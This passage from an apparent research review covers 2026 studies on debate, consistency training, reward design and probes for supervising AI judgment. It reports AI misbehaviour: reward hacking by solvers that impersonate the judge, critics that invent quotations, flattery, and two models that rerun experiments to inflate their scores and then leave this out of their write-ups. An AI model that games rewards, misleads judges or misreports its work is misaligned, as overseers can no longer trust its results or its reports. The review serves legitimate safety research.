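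*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) found a similar contrast on unfamiliar scientific topics. Its experiments collected 507 human judgments. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who read a debate, and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% among those who questioned a single adviser. The improvement looks larger than it is, because the debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing and ended only modestly above it.

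Training needs far more verdicts than people can supply, so the judge will usually be another model. Carro and colleagues got mixed results with model judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. Adding more model judges didn't significantly help. In panels of similar judges, those in the minority gave up a right answer more often than they corrected a wrong one.

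### What happens when debate supplies the reward

These experiments used debate to inform a judge but did not train the debaters. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used debate to train a Google model on competition mathematics. One copy of the model wrote a solution, another criticised it, and a weaker model voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. If six of the votes went to the solver, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure progress, so they could see what such training might do where nobody has the answers.

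When the solver trained without a critic, it learned to persuade the judge. Its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell, while its reward kept rising. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and then held steady. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so adding a critic closed about 45% of the gap between 72.6% and 77.3%.

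The steadiness matters more than the two extra points because a developer with no answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked, and so doesn't know when to stop training.

Debate also gave the critic a reason to mislead the judge. In early trials, the critic won almost every time by writing at great length, until the researchers limited it to 150 words. It was instructed to confirm correct solutions, but it received more reward when the judge rejected them, and by late in training it rarely conceded. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply made up for much of the judge's weakness.

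In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues used the answer key to reward a critic for convincing the judge of the truth. The critic improved only slowly, although the same model could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones. Convincing the judge may be even harder on a moral question, where a critic can't point to a line of faulty algebra.

### Debates with no right answer

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, staged debates on 145 moral dilemmas and matters of opinion. They asked four models for their views several times in different words, and kept only the questions on which every model was consistent. They then described to each model a judge likely to disagree with it, and let the model choose which side to argue. The models often switched to the judge's side, but they rarely switched when they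 were told nothing about the judge.

The real judge was another model instructed to be objective. When both sides wrote their arguments at the same time, the judge gave its more common verdict on a question 84.5% of the time, regardless of which models argued each side. The researchers suspect that the judge's existing views decided many verdicts, but one side may have had the better case, since some of the dilemmas were fairly easy. If the researchers are right, training on these verdicts would mostly teach a model the judge's opinions and how to defend them.

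A jury of different models might dilute one judge's opinions, but the developer then has to decide how to interpret their disagreements. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025), a jury of models was unanimous in only 38.3% of cases, and the researchers chose not to rely on it for their main findings.

The order of speaking also influenced the verdicts in Carro and colleagues' moral debates, with the judge favouring the model that spoke second and could answer the other's latest argument. A developer can remove this advantage by having both models write at the same time, but can't as easily remove the judge's moral views.

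### Rewarding the same answer under pressure

Another approach is to reward consistency. The developer asks the model a question plainly, records its answer, then asks again with an irrelevant addition such as "I think the answer is B". The developer then trains the model to bring the second answer closer to the first, which doesn't require knowing the right answer. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) reports that two versions of this method made Gemini 2.5 Flash less likely to adopt users' beliefs.

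But a user's hint is sometimes correct. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) compared four methods on two small models, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. One method uses a true reward. If a model picks B in 20% of its attempts at the plain question and in 70% after the hint, the reward pushes the 70% toward 20%.

All four methods made the models resist correct hints about as much as wrong ones. Before training, the models followed each kind of hint more than half the time on questions they got wrong without help. After training, they followed both kinds far less. Ignoring every hint is the simplest way to be consistent, so the models did not need to learn which hints to follow.

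The effect of the training also depended on where the hint appeared. The researchers had always put it before the question. When they moved it to the end, two of the methods removed less than a tenth of the models' tendency to follow wrong hints. The reward-based method worked better on Llama, but part of its apparent success on Gemma came from the model's habit of answering D, since a model that always answers D is perfectly consistent. Gemma answered D on 54% of questions without a hint.

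Training a model to be more consistent can also strengthen a fault. Suppose a model flatters the user in 70% of its answers, and a developer has it answer each question three times, then retrains it on the kind of answer that appears at least twice. Flattering answers will be in the majority 78% of the time, so the training increases flattery. If the model had started at 30%, they would be in the majority only 22% of the time, and the training would reduce flattery.

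Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested more elaborate methods, seven in all, on 108 models they had deliberately trained to misbehave. The methods generally reduced reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task. But every method increased flattery more often than it reduced it. Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training tends to weaken unstable faults and strengthen stable ones. A settled prejudice is a stable fault, so a model that consistently ranks one group's interests below another's could do so even more consistently after such training.

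### Reversing the interested party

Consistency is more informative when the change reverses who benefits. For example, a developer can present the same facts about a deposit dispute twice, once with the tenant asking for advice and once with the landlord asking. This adapts the reversed-conclusion design that researchers use on people, and it largely avoids the prior-belief objection because the model's beliefs about deposits are the same in both versions.

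*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes a benchmark that applied this idea to moral conflicts. The 11 models tested affirmed whichever side the user took in 48% of cases.

That figure puts a lower limit on the models' errors even without an answer key. If only one side of a conflict can be right, a model that supports both has given one wrong verdict out of two. Contradictions in 48% of the pairs would make at least 24% of all verdicts wrong. The true share could be much higher, since consistent verdicts can also be wrong. It could also be somewhat lower if both sides were at fault in some conflicts, or if the model was offering sympathy and not a verdict.

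Rewarding a model for giving the same verdict whichever party asks would discourage it from siding with the asker. But a model could still earn full marks by always siding with tenants or by telling everyone that both parties have a point. A developer can catch a bias toward tenants by also swapping the roles, so that the landlord does what the tenant did in the original story. To catch a model that never takes sides, the developer can include disputes in which one party is plainly at fault.

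The test is fair only if the facts stay the same. People describe quarrels in their own favour, so a model that hears each party's account may reasonably reach different verdicts.

### Rewarding a chosen conclusion

Some developers reward a model for matching a particular person's opinions. This gives them a clear score on questions of value, but the score measures fidelity to that person. Berdoz, Billeter and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Boosts Opinion Alignment in LLMs*, wanted models that could stand in for individual voters, candidates or parties. For each one they trained a separate model to write out its reasoning and then answer a policy question, with this reward:

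Reward = 0.25 × format + 0.01 × length + match

Format is the number of markers, up to four, that the model put in the right place. Length is 0 if the reasoning has the desired length and falls by one for every word fragment above or below it. Match is 1 if the answer is the one the person gave in a survey and 0 otherwise. The formula doesn't measure whether the reasoning is sound.

One question was whether it is really a big problem if some people have more of a chance in life than others. Before training, Llama 3.1 answered that it was, because everyone deserves an equal shot at success. After training on a right-leaning American's survey responses, it answered that it wasn't, because some inequality is necessary to encourage hard work. Either position is defensible, but the survey responses determined which one earned the reward, and the model learned to write reasons that led to it.

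That approach suits the researchers' purpose, which was to predict what a voter will say. If it were used to train political judgment, it would directly reward rationalization, because someone chose the conclusion before the model produced any reasons. A company would also reward rationalization, though less visibly, if it rewarded answers that its own staff found politically reasonable.

### Rewarding a model for admitting faults

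A model's account of its own work can mislead people even when they could check the work itself. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to invent a way of training language models. Each model had 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access. The researchers compared the results with a recent human method that neither model had seen.

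Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain after an adjustment for its slower training, and Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs so that chance variation would make a useless method look better. The records show that both recognised this would inflate their scores, and Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its final write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also described their methods in detail without making clear that the methods did little or borrowed from existing work.

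Owen and Bye could not tell how far this was deliberate, confused or incoherent, and two models on one task are too small a sample to tell how common it is. Still, greater capability had not produced candid reports. The write-ups resembled a one-sided expert's case, in which the statements are mostly true but the omissions mislead.

A separate reward for admitting faults could help. Suppose a judge who misses the repeated runs gives a write-up 1 point, but would give it 0.4 if it mentioned them. A model that earns only this reward does better by leaving them out. The developer then asks for a second report that lists any shortcuts, and scores it 1 if it matches the log of what the model did and 0 if it doesn't. As long as an admission in the second report never lowers the first score, a model that took the shortcut earns 2 points by admitting it there and 1 by hiding it.

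The two scores have to stay separate. If the developer deducted points from the write-up after reading an admission, training would again reward the model for hiding its faults. With separate scores, however, the shortcut still raises the write-up's score, so rewarding admissions helps the developer find misconduct but does not discourage it.

Rewarding admissions also requires a way to check them. A log can show that a model repeated an experiment, but not that it dismissed a moral objection too quickly. If a judge merely rewards admissions that sound sincere, the model can learn to confess small, plausible faults. RLCR similarly rewards a model for revealing its doubts, but it needs an answer key. Admission rewards therefore suit hidden conduct better than disputed values. These are only arguments about incentives, and measuring how much candour such training produces would take experiments.

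### Predicting changes of belief

People can test a reasoner for bias without knowing any answers by checking whether its changes of mind are predictable. Someone who knows that tomorrow's evidence will make them more confident should already be more confident today. An unbiased reasoner's current belief equals the average of the beliefs it might hold after seeing the evidence, weighted by how likely each is. Mathematicians call this the martingale property.

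Suppose you think a claim is 60% likely to be true and are about to read a report on it. Such reports are favourable 80% of the time when a claim is true and 30% of the time when it is false. The chance of a favourable report is therefore 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3, or 60%. By Bayes' rule, a favourable report should raise your belief to 80%, and an unfavourable one should lower it to 30%. The average of these two beliefs, weighted by the chance of each report, is 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 30%, or 60%. You know the report will change your belief, but the average change you should expect is zero.

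He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, applied this to language models. For each question, another model read the reasoning and estimated how strongly it supported an answer at the beginning and at the end. The researchers then fitted a straight line:

Change in belief = M × starting belief + constant

The slope, M, is the Martingale Score, which should be zero for an unbiased reasoner. If it is positive, beliefs that start high tend to rise and beliefs that start low tend to fall, so the reasoning mostly strengthens the model's initial view. The researchers call this entrenchment.

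They tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, with three sets of instructions on forecasting questions, opinions from an online forum where people invite others to change their minds, and decisions about whether to accept scientific papers. When the models reasoned step by step, M was positive in 51 of the 54 combinations. It averaged 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for papers and 0.103 for the forum. Entrenchment was thus greatest on questions of value, where no outcome can correct it. Telling the models to think critically hardly lowered the average, which was 0.072 with that instruction and 0.075 without any.

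On the forecasting questions, more entrenched combinations also had worse Brier scores. This supports the idea that the entrenchment score measures a real fault in reasoning, though it doesn't show that lowering the entrenchment score would make a model more accurate.

The score can also miss serious faults. The table shows three imaginary reasoners, with average beliefs over many questions that start at each level.

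| Reasoner | Starts at 20% | Starts at 50% | Starts at 80% | M | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entrenches its views | 14% | 50% | 86% | 0.2 | 0 |
| Never changes its mind | 20% | 50% | 80% | 0 | 0 |
| Always drifts toward yes | 30% | 60% | 90% | 0 | +10 points |

The second reasoner ignores all evidence and gets a perfect score. The third has a directional bias, which appears in the average change but not in the slope. Anyone using the test should therefore look at both figures and check that the reasoner responds to strong evidence.

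Measurement can also distort the slope. If a model states its first impression with too little confidence and becomes more confident as it works through the problem, M will be positive even though the reasoning helped. If the estimate of the starting belief contains random error, regression to the mean will lower M and hide some entrenchment. He et al. suggest using the score as a training objective. A model could satisfy that objective by never updating its beliefs, so training would also need to reward the use of evidence.

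### Comparing internal signals with stated reasons

Researchers can use a probe to find influences that a model's written reasoning leaves out. A probe is a small program that learns to predict something about the model's behaviour from the numbers inside it.

In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) asked three small models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. They called a model's reasoning motivated if the hint made it switch to the suggested answer. They set aside responses that openly mentioned the hint, then compared their probes with GPT-5 nano, a small model that tried to spot the motivated cases by reading the full written reasoning.

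A probe of a model's internal state before it wrote anything predicted motivated reasoning about as well as GPT-5 nano detected it afterwards. A probe at the end of the model's reasoning did better than GPT-5 nano, though a stronger reader might have narrowed that gap. If the model's internal state already indicates that it will adopt the hint, the reasons it then writes probably aren't what led it to do so.

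The models followed hints more often on questions of common sense than on algebra, where a calculation can contradict the hint.

Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, tested a forecasting model's stated reasons by removing evidence. They gave the model several news articles, took one away and asked again. When the missing article was among those that most influenced the forecast, the written reasoning stayed the same 23% of the time. The size of the change in the forecast correlated much more strongly with the size of the change in a probe's readings (0.57) than with changes in the written reasoning (0.22).

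When the researchers made up evidence and inserted it, the model concealed that evidence's influence less often, in only 2.9% of cases. Its reasons were therefore a more reliable guide to whether one conspicuous item mattered than to everything that mattered.

Developers have to train a probe on cases where someone already knows what influenced the answer. They can create such cases by adding a hint or removing an article, and for moral questions they could try reversing the interested party. But a probe that detects one kind of influence may not detect another. If developers also rewarded the model for passing the probe, training might change the internal signal without removing the motive.

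Howe and Carroll found that rewarding models for a goal that later instructions forbid increased their motivated reasoning. A developer who corrects a bad reward only by adding instructions should therefore check the model's reasons as well as its answers.

### Repeating human experiments on models

In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, Pate, He and colleagues (2026) gave models the materials from four political experiments that had involved 8,558 people. In one experiment, people read about an American energy law. Some expected to have to justify their party loyalty afterwards (a directional goal), and others their opinion of the law (an accuracy goal). The directional goal moved people closer to their party's position.

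The researchers tested two models from each of five companies, one designed for extended reasoning and one not. None closely reproduced the human pattern. On a scale where 1 means the model ranked the experimental conditions in the same order as people did, the highest score in any experiment was 0.53, and most were below 0.3. The extended-reasoning models matched people no better than the others. Some models declined to answer so often that the researchers had to exclude them from some comparisons, and one model from all of them.

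This doesn't show that models are free of motivated reasoning. Unlike people, these models had no party to be loyal to unless a prompt gave them one. Pate and colleagues cite earlier studies in which giving a model a political identity biased it in ways that resemble human motivated reasoning. The pressures on a model itself come from its training and from the user, so hints and reversed parties are better tests than reminders about party loyalty.

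### Larger models and longer reasoning

Few of these experiments varied a model's size or the length of its reasoning while keeping everything else the same. In Mirtaheri and Belkin's comparison, the smallest model, with about 4 billion parameters, followed hints more often than two models twice its size. But the three came from different companies, so their training may explain the difference.

The results from He and colleagues include one comparison between models from the same company. Without special instructions, DeepSeek R1, which was trained to reason at length, was less entrenched than DeepSeek V3 on all three kinds of material. On the online forum's questions, for example, R1 scored 0.050 and V3 scored 0.116. This is encouraging, but it comes from only one pair of models, and the researchers did not study the effect of such training systematically.

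Greater ability also helped when models were rewarded for reaching a chosen conclusion. On Swiss political questions, where random answers would score 50, Berdoz and colleagues' 24-billion-parameter model scored 71 for matching candidates' opinions, while two models with about 8 billion parameters scored 67 and 65. The models also came from different companies, so the gap may not be due to size alone, but it is what we would expect if more capable models are better at learning whatever is rewarded.

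Longer reasoning sometimes adds little to a judgment that the model has already made. Sarfati and colleagues made a larger forecasting model answer before it began to reason. Its early answer and confidence were mostly the same as its final ones, though reasoning made it slightly more accurate. By skipping the reasoning when the early answers agreed, they cut the text the model produced by 30% to 47% without losing accuracy. On those questions, a longer explanation would have given a reader more reasons to believe the forecast without making it more accurate.

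A more capable model is also harder to supervise. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes earlier research that compared four ways for a weaker system to oversee a stronger one. Debate worked best for a given gap in ability, but all four worked less well as the gap grew.
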